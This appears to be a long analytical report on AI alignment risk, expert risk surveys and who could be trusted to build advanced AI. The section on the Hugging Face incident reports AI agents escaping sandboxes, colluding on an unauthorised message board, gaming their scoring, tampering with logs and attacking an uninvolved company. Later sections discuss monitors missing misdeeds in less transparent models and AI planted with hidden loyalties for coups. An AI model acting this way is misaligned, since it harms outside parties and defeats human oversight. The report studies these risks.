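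*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which a larger programme of this kind could go wrong. The AI agents doing the research might sabotage it. They might fail to find a solution, but people would at least know that they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice, and people would then build the next system in the false belief that it was aligned.

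The third danger exists even if every AI researcher is honest. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks whose results people find hard to judge. One example is deciding whether a set of tests covers every important way a system could go wrong, since no test can score the answer. Chen and colleagues accept this argument, which is partly why they chose measurable faults.

So the two papers hardly contradict each other. They leave open how much of the remaining danger comes from faults that people can write tests for. Cheap automated research could make rapid progress if most of it does. But if most of the danger comes from faults that first matter once people can no longer correct the system, good scores on the ten known faults do little to answer the argument that people will get only one critical try.

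### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 reward hacking caused real damage outside a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, and it ran them in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

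OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had found a way to use an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a way of cheating that worked throughout the test, and that they then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheats and tried to tamper with the logs. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to fool it, according to Smartmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI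 laboratoří*.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one people get. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. This may well be right, but it isn't reassuring, because a machine can do harm without malice, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom warned. The July agents had the modest goal of getting a good score, and they attacked an uninvolved company to achieve it.

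The incident is evidence that a developer can train a model extensively, put it in a sealed environment and still fail to predict what many copies will do when they work together. It is poor evidence that these agents wanted power for its own sake. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss such group behavior. But people did find out, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened, so engineers can still learn from it.

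The investigation was also small, with three people who had six days. OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident and could redact the report. The investigators state that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

### When a safer model is harder to watch

People understood the July attack, and caught the cheating in Chen's experiment, largely by reading what the agents had written. This works only as long as a model's written reasoning and messages reflect what it is doing. OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics cited by Insider.gr, notes that OpenAI describes Astra as safer than its earlier models, but that it may also be less transparent.

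If a new model is less transparent than the last, it is harder to tell whether it is safer. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's serious misdeeds and finds nine in a large set of trials, so the true number is about ten. The next model's reasoning is harder to follow, so the monitor catches only 30% and finds six in the same number of trials. The developer could announce that misdeeds had fallen by a third, although the true number had doubled to about 20. These figures are invented, and Astra may really be safer. But a low count means little without knowing how many misdeeds the monitor misses, which is harder to estimate for a less transparent model.

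The claim that Astra is safer also comes from OpenAI itself. Developers usually rate the risk of their own models. They choose the tests, run them and decide what counts as a pass, and they have a great deal of money at stake in the result. The experiment by Chen and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, since Anthropic's models both did the research and checked it for cheating. But the team has published its code and benchmarks, and anyone can download most of the small models it used, so other researchers can repeat that part of the work. They would need Anthropic's help to repeat the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8.

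### What specialists make of the companies' plans

Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and is a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He now runs research at Resolution, a non-profit he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. In an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, which Reed recorded on 29 June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, Irving said that the leading companies all have some version of the same plan:

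- Character training tries to give a model good dispositions. Anthropic mostly explains its values to the model and adds a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to humans.
- Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help supervise the training of AI systems, so that supervision keeps up as the models become more capable than people.
- Monitoring watches the models' behaviour, and where possible their internal workings, for signs of trouble that the developer can then train away.

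Irving thinks this mixture could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will, and he calls the situation "very dicey". His main worry is what he calls a phase shift. Everything the companies know comes from models that are in many ways less capable than the people supervising them. Nobody has data on models that exceed human ability, and good behaviour may not carry over to them.

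Irving gives an example from DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that this was a weak model and that a more capable one would extend the rule to poems. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but replied that Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable had just refused to discuss his rental contract because it classed the question as something like a cyberattack. These are only anecdotes, and the failures are far less serious than an AI taking over the world, but they show that a model can learn a rule in one setting and misapply it in another, and that its makers may discover this only by trying it.

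Scalable oversight has a more specific problem. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with people in place of the AI systems, debating a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Irving recalls that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, because neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there must be one, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake would point to it. Irving says nobody has a good solution yet.

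Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of general AI at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, reports that Shah expects people to see problems coming. Shah accepts that there is some risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. But he thinks researchers can already work on the underlying problems, such as supervising systems that outperform humans and understanding what goes on inside them.

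Reed also put one of Shah's arguments to Irving. Shah argues that companies will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be useful, so models won't learn to attempt it. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model could spend a week writing a plan that takes years, then carry it out in pieces of a week or less. His reply shows that short training tasks don't make a long plan impossible, but not that training is likely to produce a model that would try to carry one out. Neither he nor Shah has much evidence on that question.

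Shah and Irving disagree more fundamentally about how sudden the phase shift will be. Shah's confidence in learning along the way is reasonable if capability passes the human level gradually, but if it jumps, Irving has reason to distrust the earlier data.

Paul Christiano also thinks people can learn useful things beforehand, but he is worried about timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

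### Estimates from insiders

Christiano was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. Other researchers gave numbers. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects three of them, and Smartmania reports a fourth, from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind:

| Researcher | Estimated chance of extinction | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
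| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years | Not stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | About 50% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These figures may be closer than they look. Someone who agreed with Williams, but thought there was only a 15% chance that the world would do nothing, would put the risk from inaction at about 10%. The figures are also a poor guide to what most researchers think, because alarmed people have more reason to speak up. Nanda and Irving gave theirs in video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. By the time of Smartmania's report, Palisade had published 12 of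 the 22 interviews it recorded.

### What a wider survey found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much broader sample since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, after rounds with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The group collected the new answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate the models and incidents of 2026.

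Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, details the survey's method and results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered it, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the new round, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

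The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. Only 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher, so a slightly different group of respondents could easily have produced a lower median.

People often repeat the result carelessly. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive under machines they can't control, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the 10% is extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that made the same mistake with the 5% figure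 from 2023.

With a response rate of 10%, the results also depend heavily on who chose to answer. If 51% of respondents gave a risk of 10% or more, they make up about 5% of everyone invited. The other 90% could in principle think anything, though their views are unlikely to differ that much from respondents'. Katja Grace, who leads the research, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. But there are plausible biases in both directions. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

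People who came to a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI answered a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference between their answers and the researchers' partly to self-selection among those who attended.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The same respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Different definitions may explain some of that 56-year gap, but people with a settled forecast seem unlikely to give both answers. Given this sensitivity to wording, a 10% chance of catastrophe is also a rough figure.

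### Why a median isn't a probability

Even a perfect survey would measure only opinion, and AI Impacts warns that expert opinion may be inaccurate on questions like this. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The survey still shows that concern extends well beyond a few activists or disaffected employees, since about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction.

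The headline question also doesn't measure how hard alignment is. A person might answer 10% because they think alignment is fairly easy, or they might think it nearly hopeless but expect governments to stop the technology or superintelligence to remain far off. To measure the difficulty, a survey would have to ask how likely researchers are to solve alignment by a given date if development continues at its present speed.

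Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The concern about automation applies to Chen's experiment, because agents that can improve a model's honesty by running hundreds of trials may soon be able to improve its capabilities in the same way.

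The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. Even if the sample were random, a survey of this size could be off by about ten points, and "plausible" is a much weaker claim than "probable".

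AI researchers also often worry more about other harms than about extinction. According to Portfolio, when another study asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers are consistent with a median estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, because someone can take that risk seriously and still be more troubled by harms that seem certain.

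The respondents also disagree about speed. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 29% the present pace and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Like Ruth and Omar, two researchers who both put the risk at 10% can disagree about pace when one is more afraid of whoever would take the lead if the careful builders slowed down.

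## Who could be trusted to build it?

Who builds the AI would matter more if alignment succeeded, because the AI would then serve its controllers' purposes, whatever they were, instead of escaping their control. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, from robot armies to the information people see. He therefore wants democratic processes to decide what those systems value.

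There is also a case for caring less about who builds it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers what might happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically all the work people do, opened up the resources of space. A single, slightly generous owner of 1,000 galaxies could give every living person about ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. But Bostrom also warns that generous people may not stay generous after such a transformation, and that many people want things like status, which nobody can give to everyone. Sparrow's objection to kind masters applies here too, because people who live on a ruler's gifts depend on the ruler's goodwill, however large the gifts are.

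### Four things to ask of a builder

Trustworthiness has four parts, and a builder can have any one of them while lacking the other three.

- Competence is the ability to make the system do what its builder means and to stop others from stealing it. A secret weapons laboratory might have this ability while it works for a dictator, races a rival and answers to nobody outside.
- Intentions are what the builder wants the system for. A group of idealists may sincerely want to help everyone, yet lack the skill, depend on a donor who demands quick results and let no outsider check their work.
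- Incentives are the rewards and pressures that act on the builder as the work goes on. A company with no rival close behind loses little by taking its time, but its engineers may be careless, its owner may want power and its records may be closed.
- Accountability is other people's ability to see what the builder is doing and to stop or punish it. A ministry might report every step to parliament and still bungle the work, hope to use the AI to win the next election and cut corners to beat a foreign competitor.

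Accountability is the part that protects people when they have misjudged the other three. A superintelligence could destroy it more easily than the others, because a builder who controlled one might no longer have to fear courts or voters.

### Taking the choice away from the programmers

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is an attempt to make the programmers' own values matter as little as possible. Programmers who wrote their moral opinions into a superintelligence might fix those opinions for good, along with mistakes that later generations would have noticed. He proposed that they write a procedure for finding out what humanity wants:

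1. The AI studies people and models what they want and believe.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. If someone picks box A because he wants a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B.
3. It looks for wishes on which these predictions agree. It acts on those and holds back where people would still disagree.

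In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser describes a version in which a "seed AI" does this work and then gives the result to a superintelligent successor as its goal.

The proposal also has a political purpose. If the procedure gives the same answer whoever runs it, nobody gains by seizing the project. But it restrains only a builder who chooses to use it, and that builder must still decide who counts as human and what counts as a value. Muehlhauser asks whether infants, people with severe brain damage and minds copied into computers would qualify as human, and whether a person's "values" are the signals in the brain's reward system or the views they would hold after reflection. Different answers would produce different results, so the programmers would keep some of the power they meant to give up.

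Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also criticized this proposal for neglecting politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he argued that the Singularity Institute was unlikely to build a true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist whose 1977 patent application for an encryption device had met a similar response. The example only partly supports him, because he added that cryptography research later spread so widely that the government more or less gave up trying to suppress it.

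Hibbard also doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge. If they did not, Yudkowsky's AI might decline to create any superintelligent minds, but other builders could still create them by other methods. This objection is hard to answer without politics, because somebody would have to restrain those builders.

In the later dialogue, Hibbard said he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for their benefit. He complained that experts who dismissed AI's dangers on television considered only the risk that it would escape control. He wanted the public to understand the technology and control it democratically, and he hoped for a political movement like those for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control.

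Muehlhauser took the political danger seriously but thought Hibbard underestimated the technical one. Hibbard argued that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity must be clever enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that capability does not imply motivation. He said that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also doubted that either ordinary voters or experts would make wise decisions about something so complicated.

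Muehlhauser is right about motivation, but democratic control can be useful even if voters aren't wise. It lets people remove rulers who turn out badly, including those they chose by mistake. Its weakness is that a majority can use its power against a minority. Hibbard saw the same difficulty in any attempt to combine everyone's values, because some groups want to subjugate or destroy others. He suggested that "semantic surgery" might have to remove such wishes before the AI acted on the rest. Someone would still have to be trusted to decide which wishes to remove.

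How much weight to give each danger can change which builder looks best. Suppose a brilliant but secretive company has a 90% chance of making an AI that obeys it, and a 50% chance of using an obedient AI well. A clumsier public body has a 60% chance of making its AI obey and a 90% chance of using it well:

| | AI obeys and does good | AI obeys and its controllers abuse it | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
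| Secretive company | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Public body | 54% | 6% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show why two people who agree on every number might choose differently. The public body is more likely to produce a good result, but someone who thinks extinction is far worse than tyranny might still prefer the company, especially if they hope a later generation could overthrow the tyrants.

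One reader of the dialogue on LessWrong doubted that anyone would build an AI to serve an exclusive club. He argued that people would "throw a fit" if they saw a project was unfair, so a project to help everyone would more easily attract money and support. Another reader suggested replacing "AI project" with "company" in that argument. Investors do finance companies that promise to benefit their owners, so the need for support is a weak guarantee of good intentions.

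### Should a small charity try?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether the Singularity Institute itself deserved this kind of trust. People had repeatedly asked him to assess the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it.

He praised the sincere wish of the Institute's staff to help the world, but many of his complaints concerned competence. The Institute hoped to develop AI and a theory of friendliness before anyone else developed AI, yet it published little for its size and spent much of its time on blog posts and rationality training. Its people seemed to believe they reasoned better than everyone else, but they had no impressive achievement to support the belief and had passed up chances to test it. In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its $541,080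 budget for the year, which he saw as a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

He also thought that even an excellent group would probably fail. He imagined that the Institute had designed an AI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the Institute's argument. He thought that switching the AI on and letting it reshape the world would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that their schemes are secure, yet still find that a proof was wrong or had defined security badly.

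The 90% figure is an intuition, and Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for it. But his objection resembles the one-critical-try argument and applies to any builder, no matter how skilled.

He suggested building "tools" rather than "agents". A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries the action out. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because nearly all software was. Developers have since built agents in large numbers, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face, so he misjudged what they would choose, though he may still be right that tools are safer. He had considered that competitors might build agents to gain power quickly, and he concluded that people that reckless wouldn't bother with a theory of friendliness either, so the world would need some way of stopping them.

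Muehlhauser, who was running the Institute by then, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted the admission in the Institute's favour, but noted that the new leaders hadn't been there long enough for anyone to judge them.

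Karnofsky later put similar questions to Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in person. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with friendliness and probably wouldn't start, so the mission was to "just go do it". He didn't insist that the work happen in "MIRI's basement", but he thought the builders would need, from the beginning, far more concern for safety than any existing AI project showed. He had never had much hope of making a careless project's AI safe by giving the project some results when it was about to destroy the world.

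Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, disagreed. He thought the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development a builder could add it. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also took part and doubted that every component of a system had to be designed around safety.

This technical disagreement affects how much a builder has to care about safety. If people can add safety to a nearly finished system, a fairly indifferent builder might be acceptable as long as the law forced it to use the best methods. If concern for safety has to shape the whole design, an inspector cannot add it at the end. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives Steinhardt some support because their agents corrected faults in existing models, but people knew how to measure those faults.

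### Seizing power without needing people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why capable people whose AI obeys them could seize power even in an established democracy.

Nobody seizes a country alone. A would-be ruler needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and technicians who will keep essential services running, and any of them may refuse. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI that could do these people's jobs would remove the need for their consent. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could exploit this:

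- A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. He might do this quite openly, since armies have an obvious reason to want machines that follow orders.
- The leaders of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and then carry out a coup for whoever built them.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves. With superhuman help in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they could increase their power gradually until they were able to take over.

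To counter these dangers, they propose that developers write and enforce rules against misuse, including by their own leaders, and audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has a monopoly. Governments, they argue, should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would affect only some of those systems.

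These are sensible precautions, though none is complete. Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty that shows itself only after a signal they don't know to send. Sharing powerful systems gives more people the chance to steal or misuse them. A rule that an AI must refuse to help with a coup works only if the AI can recognise one, which could be difficult in a constitutional crisis where both sides claim to be defending the law. Outsiders also need to enforce the rules, because the people who train the system are the best placed to plant a hidden loyalty in it.

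A LessWrong reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, they would have made it easier for the AI to take over. Reducing the risk of a human coup could therefore also reduce the risk of an AI takeover, though people sometimes treat the two as a trade-off.

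### Five possible builders

The main candidates are weak in different places:

| Builder | Competence | Intentions | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dedicated group | Too little money and computing power | Possibly the best, but hard to verify | Little commercial pressure | Almost none |
| Competing companies | High | Mixed, and owners can change | Rivals punish delay | Regulators, courts, customers and shareholders |
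| One state's project | Large resources, perhaps slow management | Those of whoever governs | No domestic race, but still a foreign one | Voters and legislators, if secrecy allows |
| International consortium | Pooled resources, slower decisions | Members can restrain one another | More room to pause if it has a large lead | Strong among members, weak towards outsiders |
| Everyone, openly | From expert to reckless | Every kind | Hard for anyone to slow down | Outsiders can inspect, but nobody can recall a release |

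A small group's great advantage is that it can put safety first without satisfying shareholders or generals. But cost is now an even more basic problem for it than those Hibbard and Karnofsky raised. On current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft proposal from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Unless somebody discovers a far cheaper method, a small group can advise and criticise whoever builds the AI, but can't build it itself.

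### Companies with shareholders everywhere

Competing companies have the skill and money to build advanced AI, and none has a monopoly on it. Courts, regulators and customers also already have ways of dealing with companies. Bostrom's "open global investment" model would keep these advantages and spread the benefits. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide and follow safety rules set by the host country, which would promise not to confiscate the companies. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" in an ideal form, and says he isn't proposing it with a very high level of conviction.

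He expects benefits besides the money. Property law is old and well tested, so it may survive the strain of AGI better than an institution invented for the purpose. If a rival country's leading families, pension funds and government own part of the company, they have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. The company and the host government would also each hold some power over the other, making it harder for either to seize everything.

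Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to show that this would be fairer than a national project. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a US project belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, but it is enough to show that a government project isn't necessarily more inclusive.

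However, shared ownership does not guarantee shared control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would like both votes and profits to be widely distributed. But founders usually prefer to keep control, and he concedes that this is one reason several AI companies have stayed private.

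Competition also makes restraint harder, which worries advocates of a single project. If one company refuses to sell something harmful, another may sell it, and a leader with rivals close behind can't stop for months to test its safeguards. The risk also grows with the number of builders. If 20 companies each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 33%.

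Bostrom leaves open whether there should be many companies or only one, which the government could create by merging competitors or denying them licences. A single company would have more time to be careful, but it would be a state-protected monopoly. Either way, he expects AI to develop faster than anyone can write regulations. Much would then depend on the values and competence of the people in charge, so he suggests putting government representatives inside the company.

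### One country's project

A national project would go further and place the work under the state, as the US did with the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. This would end the race between the country's own companies and give foreign spies fewer targets. In a democracy, elected leaders would be responsible for the result.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examine whether Western countries should centralise their work into a single project, probably with heavy involvement from the US government. They find that the effect on the race with China is uncertain, since a larger lead might let the US slow down when it needed to, but creating the project might also persuade China to speed up. A single project could also suffer from bureaucracy, with no competitor to expose its mistakes. According to Forethought's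 summary, they consider the overall answer very unclear and tentatively guess that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. They recommend improving whichever arrangement the world ends up with rather than campaigning for a single project.

Their caution is reasonable, because secrecy can undermine the democratic control that makes a state project attractive. Bostrom notes that only a few leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. A national AGI project would also put the most capable AI and the armed forces under the same leader, who could more easily replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines. And even if an American project served Americans well, it would give the other 95.8% of humanity no vote.

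A state could reduce the danger by limiting its project's monopoly to training the most capable basic models, which competing private companies would then adapt and sell. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or choose who received which services. But it would still have the models before anyone else, so somebody outside it would have to make sure it never used them for itself.

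### A club of democracies

An international consortium would let governments watch one another. Bostrom discusses a project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world. Physicists have little need for secrecy, but an AGI project would have to stop people from stealing models that weren't yet safe.

Forethought proposes a smaller group modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which help supply the world's advanced chips. They would hire one or more existing companies to do the technical work and ban training the most advanced AI outside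 the project.

The US would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone, and no coalition could decide anything without it. The other members would have real power only over major decisions, which would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

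Forethought favours a coalition partly because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so most members are unlikely to want it at the same time. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to become a dictator, the chance that five or more did would be less than one in a thousand. But this argument works best when votes are equal. With the US holding 52% of the votes, the chance that a would-be dictator controls ordinary decisions is still 10%.

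Forethought justifies the American majority by arguing that the US would probably refuse to join without it, and adds physical safeguards in case the US breaks the agreement. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the US, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These controls could make the other members' votes matter, but they might also let one nervous or hostile government stop the project at a critical moment. Bostrom suggests a variant for his company that addresses this risk, in which shutting down the data centres would take any two-thirds of a chosen group, so no country could do it alone.

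Most of the world would have no founding vote, which Forethought admits is unjust. Countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models would share 10% of the equity and receive cheap access to the technology, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder. If it refused, the club might turn a race between companies into a race between blocs. Bostrom observes that the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by creating a competing network with its allies. He adds that no joint laboratory would end rival projects without a binding agreement to stop them.

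Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project should be explicitly temporary, in case its members end up governing the world. The draft treaty therefore requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This is a good provision, but it depends on the founders being willing to give up more power than anyone in history has had.

### Giving it to everyone

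Open development would avoid the need to choose a builder. If researchers published their models and methods, a small group would find it harder to keep superhuman capabilities to itself, and independent experts could search the models for hidden loyalties. But nobody can recall a published model, users can remove its safeguards, and even the most reckless developer can build on the most careful one's work. Power would also remain uneven, because an organisation with a million chips can run far more copies of the same model than someone with a laptop.

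The effects of openness depend on what people publish. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks that openness about safety methods and a project's goals is probably good in the short and long run. Openness about source code and scientific advances could leave competitors so close together when advanced AI arrives that a builder who stopped for safety would lose the race. A builder could therefore publish its goals and safety research, and let independent inspectors examine its models, without releasing them publicly.

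## What does the record of the present builders show?

Companies build the most capable AI systems today, so they have a longer record than any other candidate. They have dropped some promises and made some expensive sacrifices, and in a few cases the same company did both within a year. Outsiders can confirm only part of this, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### Promises that changed

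In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping that project. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

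A pledge like this could end a race between two careful builders who hurry only because each fears the other. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was value-aligned, how careful it was and how close it was to succeeding. To act on the pledge, OpenAI would have had to concede that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and no outsider could force it to do that.

OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, leave out the pledge (Euronews, 2026). index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares the two texts and quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that it is now "a much larger force in the world". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Euronews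 treats the post as a clue to why OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI, but the post doesn't directly explain the missing pledge. Still, someone who holds this view has a reason not to help a single rival get there first, and the view is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing.

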